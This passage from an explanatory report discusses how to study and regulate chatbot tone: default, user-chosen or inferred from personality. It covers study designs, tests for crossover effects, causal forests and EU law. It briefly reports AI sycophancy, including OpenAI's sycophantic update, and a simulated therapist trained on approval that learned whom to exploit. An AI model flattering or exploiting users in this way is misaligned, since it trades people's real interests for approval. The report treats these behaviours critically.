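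In the earlier invented example, warmth helps 70% of users and harms the other 30%. Suppose a chatbot that infers each user's group is right 65% of the time. Suppose also that when users choose for themselves, 90% of each group pick the warm tone because they enjoy it.

| How the tone is set | Users who get the warm tone | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: neutral for everyone | 0% | 0 |
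| Fixed: warm for everyone | 100% | 0.060 |
| Inferred | 56% | 0.084 |
| Random, same proportions as inferred | 56% | 0.034 |
| Chosen | 90% | 0.054 |
| Random, same proportions as chosen | 90% | 0.054 |

A company that compared the inferring chatbot only with its old neutral one would credit inference with the whole 0.084-point gain, but a chatbot that was warm with everyone would achieve 0.060 of that. The comparison with the random mix shows that the guesses carry useful information, which adds 0.050 points. Letting users choose the tone does no better than the random mix here, because what people enjoy is unrelated to what helps them.

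Real users may also benefit from feeling in control. To measure this separately, researchers could ask everyone beforehand which tone they prefer, then give some people that tone without offering a choice.

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the full comparison needs about 6,000 people in each group to detect the 0.050-point advantage of inference over the random mix, and about 27,000 to detect the 0.024-point advantage of inference over warmth for everyone. A large company could easily run a study this size, but few universities could.

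Researchers can get a first estimate with fewer resources by assigning every tone at random and recording what the system would have guessed about each user. They then look only at the people who got the tone that the system would have picked, and weight the results so that each tone counts in the right proportion. This estimates how well the rule would work, but it can't show how people react when they realise that a chatbot has profiled them.

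### Testing whether an effect changes direction

Researchers can use an ordinary interaction test to check whether a tone's effect differs between groups. To justify giving the groups different tones, they need to know whether the effect reverses between groups. This is called a disordinal interaction, or a "qualitative" or "crossover" interaction in medical statistics. Gail and Simon published a test for it in 1985.

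For each group, the researchers divide the estimated effect by its standard error and square the result. They add up these squares separately for the groups that the tone seems to help and the groups it seems to harm. They then compare the smaller total with a threshold that depends on the number of groups. If that total is below the threshold, all the true effects could plausibly point the same way.

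With two groups, Gail and Simon's test is significant at the 5% level only if the benefit and the harm are each at least 1.645 standard errors from zero. It is therefore much more demanding than an ordinary interaction test. In the 70/30 example, an ordinary test needs about 230 users for an 80% chance of finding the interaction, while Gail and Simon's test needs about 490 for the same chance of confirming that the effect reverses between groups.

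In LEADER, a large trial of a diabetes drug, an ordinary test showed a borderline difference in the drug's effect between patients in the United States and those elsewhere (p = 0.049), according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*. But Gail and Simon's test showed no evidence of a reversal (p = 0.40). With two groups, a p value of 0.40 implies that one of the effects was only about a quarter of a standard error from zero.

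A result like this doesn't rule out a reversal, because the test often misses real ones. In *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (1993), Piantadosi and Gail proposed a "range test", which uses only the largest and smallest standardised effects and has more power in some situations. But *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both tests as biased and not very powerful. A company shouldn't treat a non-significant result as proof of safety, particularly if the estimate for one group suggests serious harm.

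### Searching for groups nobody predicted

Researchers often don't know which groups to compare. If they test each of the Big Five traits against four outcomes, they run 20 tests. Even if no real interactions exist, 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real interactions harder to find. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination. Peterson, for example, found that the best lesson depended on ability and anxiety together.

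A *causal forest* searches for such combinations automatically. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed the method from a common prediction technique. The program looks for the characteristic and cut-off that divide people into two groups with the most different treatment effects. For a chatbot, it might find that warmth helps people who score below 6 on a knowledge quiz more than it helps the rest. It then divides each group again, perhaps by anxiety, building a "tree". The forest combines many trees, each grown from a different part of the data, to estimate the effect for a person with given characteristics.

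*Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) gives an example of why this kind of search matters. Many studies had found that admitting suicidal emergency patients to hospital had no average effect on later suicidal behaviour. Ross and colleagues later studied individual differences and found that admission helped one group of patients and harmed another. But doctors had decided whom to admit, so the admitted patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. A company can avoid this problem by assigning tones at random.

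A forest can also find false patterns, because it searches for the largest differences and some of those are due to chance. One safeguard, called *honesty*, is to use some people's results to form the groups and other people's to estimate the effects. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that this requires large samples, and cites simulations of a randomised trial in which forests without honesty did better.

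Sverdrup and colleagues warn that the estimates for individuals are very uncertain and recommend checking the results on people whose data the forest hasn't used. For example, researchers could rank new users by how much the forest predicts warmth will help them, then check whether warmth helps the top fifth more than the bottom fifth. A forest can't find a group if the researchers didn't record the characteristic that defines it.

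### Switching tones within one person

All of these methods compare different people. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could instead get a warm tone on some days and a neutral one on others, in random order. After enough switches, researchers could estimate the tone's effect on that person without knowing anything about their personality.

If a tone changes someone's daily score by half of its normal day-to-day standard deviation, researchers need about 63 days with each tone for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is about four months in total, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Researchers can shorten the test by combining many people's results, but then they learn more about how much the effects vary than about any one person. The method also requires tasks that people can repeat, so it doesn't work for one-time tasks such as finding a particular embassy.

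Another problem is that a tone's effect may carry over to the next day. Suppose a warm day lowers someone's score for noticing errors by 4 points that day and by 2 points the next, because they still trust the chatbot. If the chatbot were always warm, their score would stay 6 points below normal after the first day. But if the tones alternate daily, their score is 4 points below normal on warm days and 2 points below on neutral days, so the study finds a difference of only 2 points and underestimates the lasting harm by two thirds.

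Researchers can reduce this error by keeping each tone for a week or more and ignoring the first few days. They should also turn off the chatbot's memory, which could carry one tone into the next. Neither precaution helps if the change is permanent, for example if someone stops checking the chatbot's answers for good after a month of warm ones.

### One careful default

With a single default tone, a company can correct a problem such as sycophancy for everyone at once, without collecting personal data or guessing who is vulnerable. It can also test one tone far more thoroughly than a dozen. Many of the differences between people in tone studies are either uncertain or ordinal, meaning that the same tone works best for everyone but by different amounts. A well-chosen default may therefore be almost as good for most users as a tone adapted to them.

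The main objection to a default tone is that people can't escape it if it is wrong for them. McLaren's more knowledgeable chemistry students, for example, may have learned less from a polite tutor, and a polite default would give all such students the wrong tone. Mistakes also spread quickly, as when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to users within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can’t capture every preference". That is true of what people like, but a default that disappoints some users may still serve them well.

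### Letting users choose

If users set the tone themselves, the chatbot doesn't have to guess their personality, and they can see the setting and change it. They also know things that a chatbot doesn't, such as whether they want comfort or just a quick answer. The 2026 study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, in which 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality during conversations, suggests that people would use this control in different ways. By the end of the conversation about a stressful deadline, about 47% had made the chatbot lively and engaging as well as helpful, while another 38% had kept it helpful but subdued.

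Average trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85, but the first score was for trust in AI generally and the second for trust in this chatbot, so the sliders may not have caused the rise. A quarter of participants said the sliders made little difference. The published account is also inconsistent about how people used them. The results section places 63% in a group that kept experimenting during the deadline task, but the discussion says most people settled on a tone early.

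The deeper objection is that people may choose a tone they like even if it doesn't help them. Peterson's students preferred lessons that taught them less, and Cheng's participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues measured only people's impressions, so they couldn't tell whether the chosen tones helped. One participant did say that a harsh setting was affecting how they saw their team and their own ability to lead.

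Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend keeping the chatbot engaging, decent and helpful by default and letting users adjust traits such as neuroticism and subservience. Letting users adjust subservience is risky, because those who turn it up may get more agreement as well as a humbler manner. A company could let users choose warmth, formality and length, but not accuracy or willingness to disagree. It would then have to check that a warmer setting doesn't change those last two, because the Oxford experiments suggest it may.

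### Letting the chatbot infer the tone

Inferring the right tone from a user's messages could help people who never open a settings menu or who misjudge what they need. A beginner may not realise how little she knows about tenancy law, but her questions may reveal it. If a company trained its system on what improves people's work, the system might choose a tone that a user wouldn't have picked but would benefit from.

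Chatbots' guesses about personality are currently too poor to justify adapting tone to them. An ordinary assistant places about 46% of people in the wrong half of a trait's range, and wrong guesses about users often follow stereotypes. People also can't easily correct a guess they can't see. A worse possibility, as the simulated therapist shows, is that a system trained on approval learns whom it can exploit.

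Inference is easier to defend when it concerns the task and the user can overrule it. After several basic questions, a chatbot could ask, "Would you like me to explain the terms as we go?" The user then decides, and a wrong guess leads only to one unnecessary question. This compromise also needs testing, since some people may find the offer patronising.

### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm.

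A chatbot that used human-like emotion to make children dependent on it could therefore break the law. Speaking more slowly to an older user wouldn't, and neither would making a companion chatbot more appealing, unless serious harm was likely. This ban doesn't cover loneliness or personality traits such as neuroticism. A separate ban on harmful manipulation may cover them, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

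Authorities normally judge whether a system distorts behaviour by its effect on an "average" individual in the targeted group. The Commission accepts that this may not work for highly personalised manipulation, and allows authorities to examine the effect on specific people instead. Without that exception, authorities might clear a chatbot that harmed a small minority.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Act's latest amendment to July 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the amendment's new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 and concern sexual images made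 without consent and child sexual abuse material rather than tone.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies more to guessing a user's traits than to adapting the chatbot's tone. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their preferences or behaviour, so estimating a user's extraversion from their chats would count. The company would need a legal basis for this and would have to tell users about it, and users could ask to see the data. Stricter rules apply to health data, which could include a guess that someone has depression.

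The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Choosing a warmer greeting would probably not qualify. A tone that led someone to miss a legal deadline could seriously harm that person, but it would be hard to argue that choosing the tone was itself such a decision.

These privacy rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. They want to keep the current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules remain in force.
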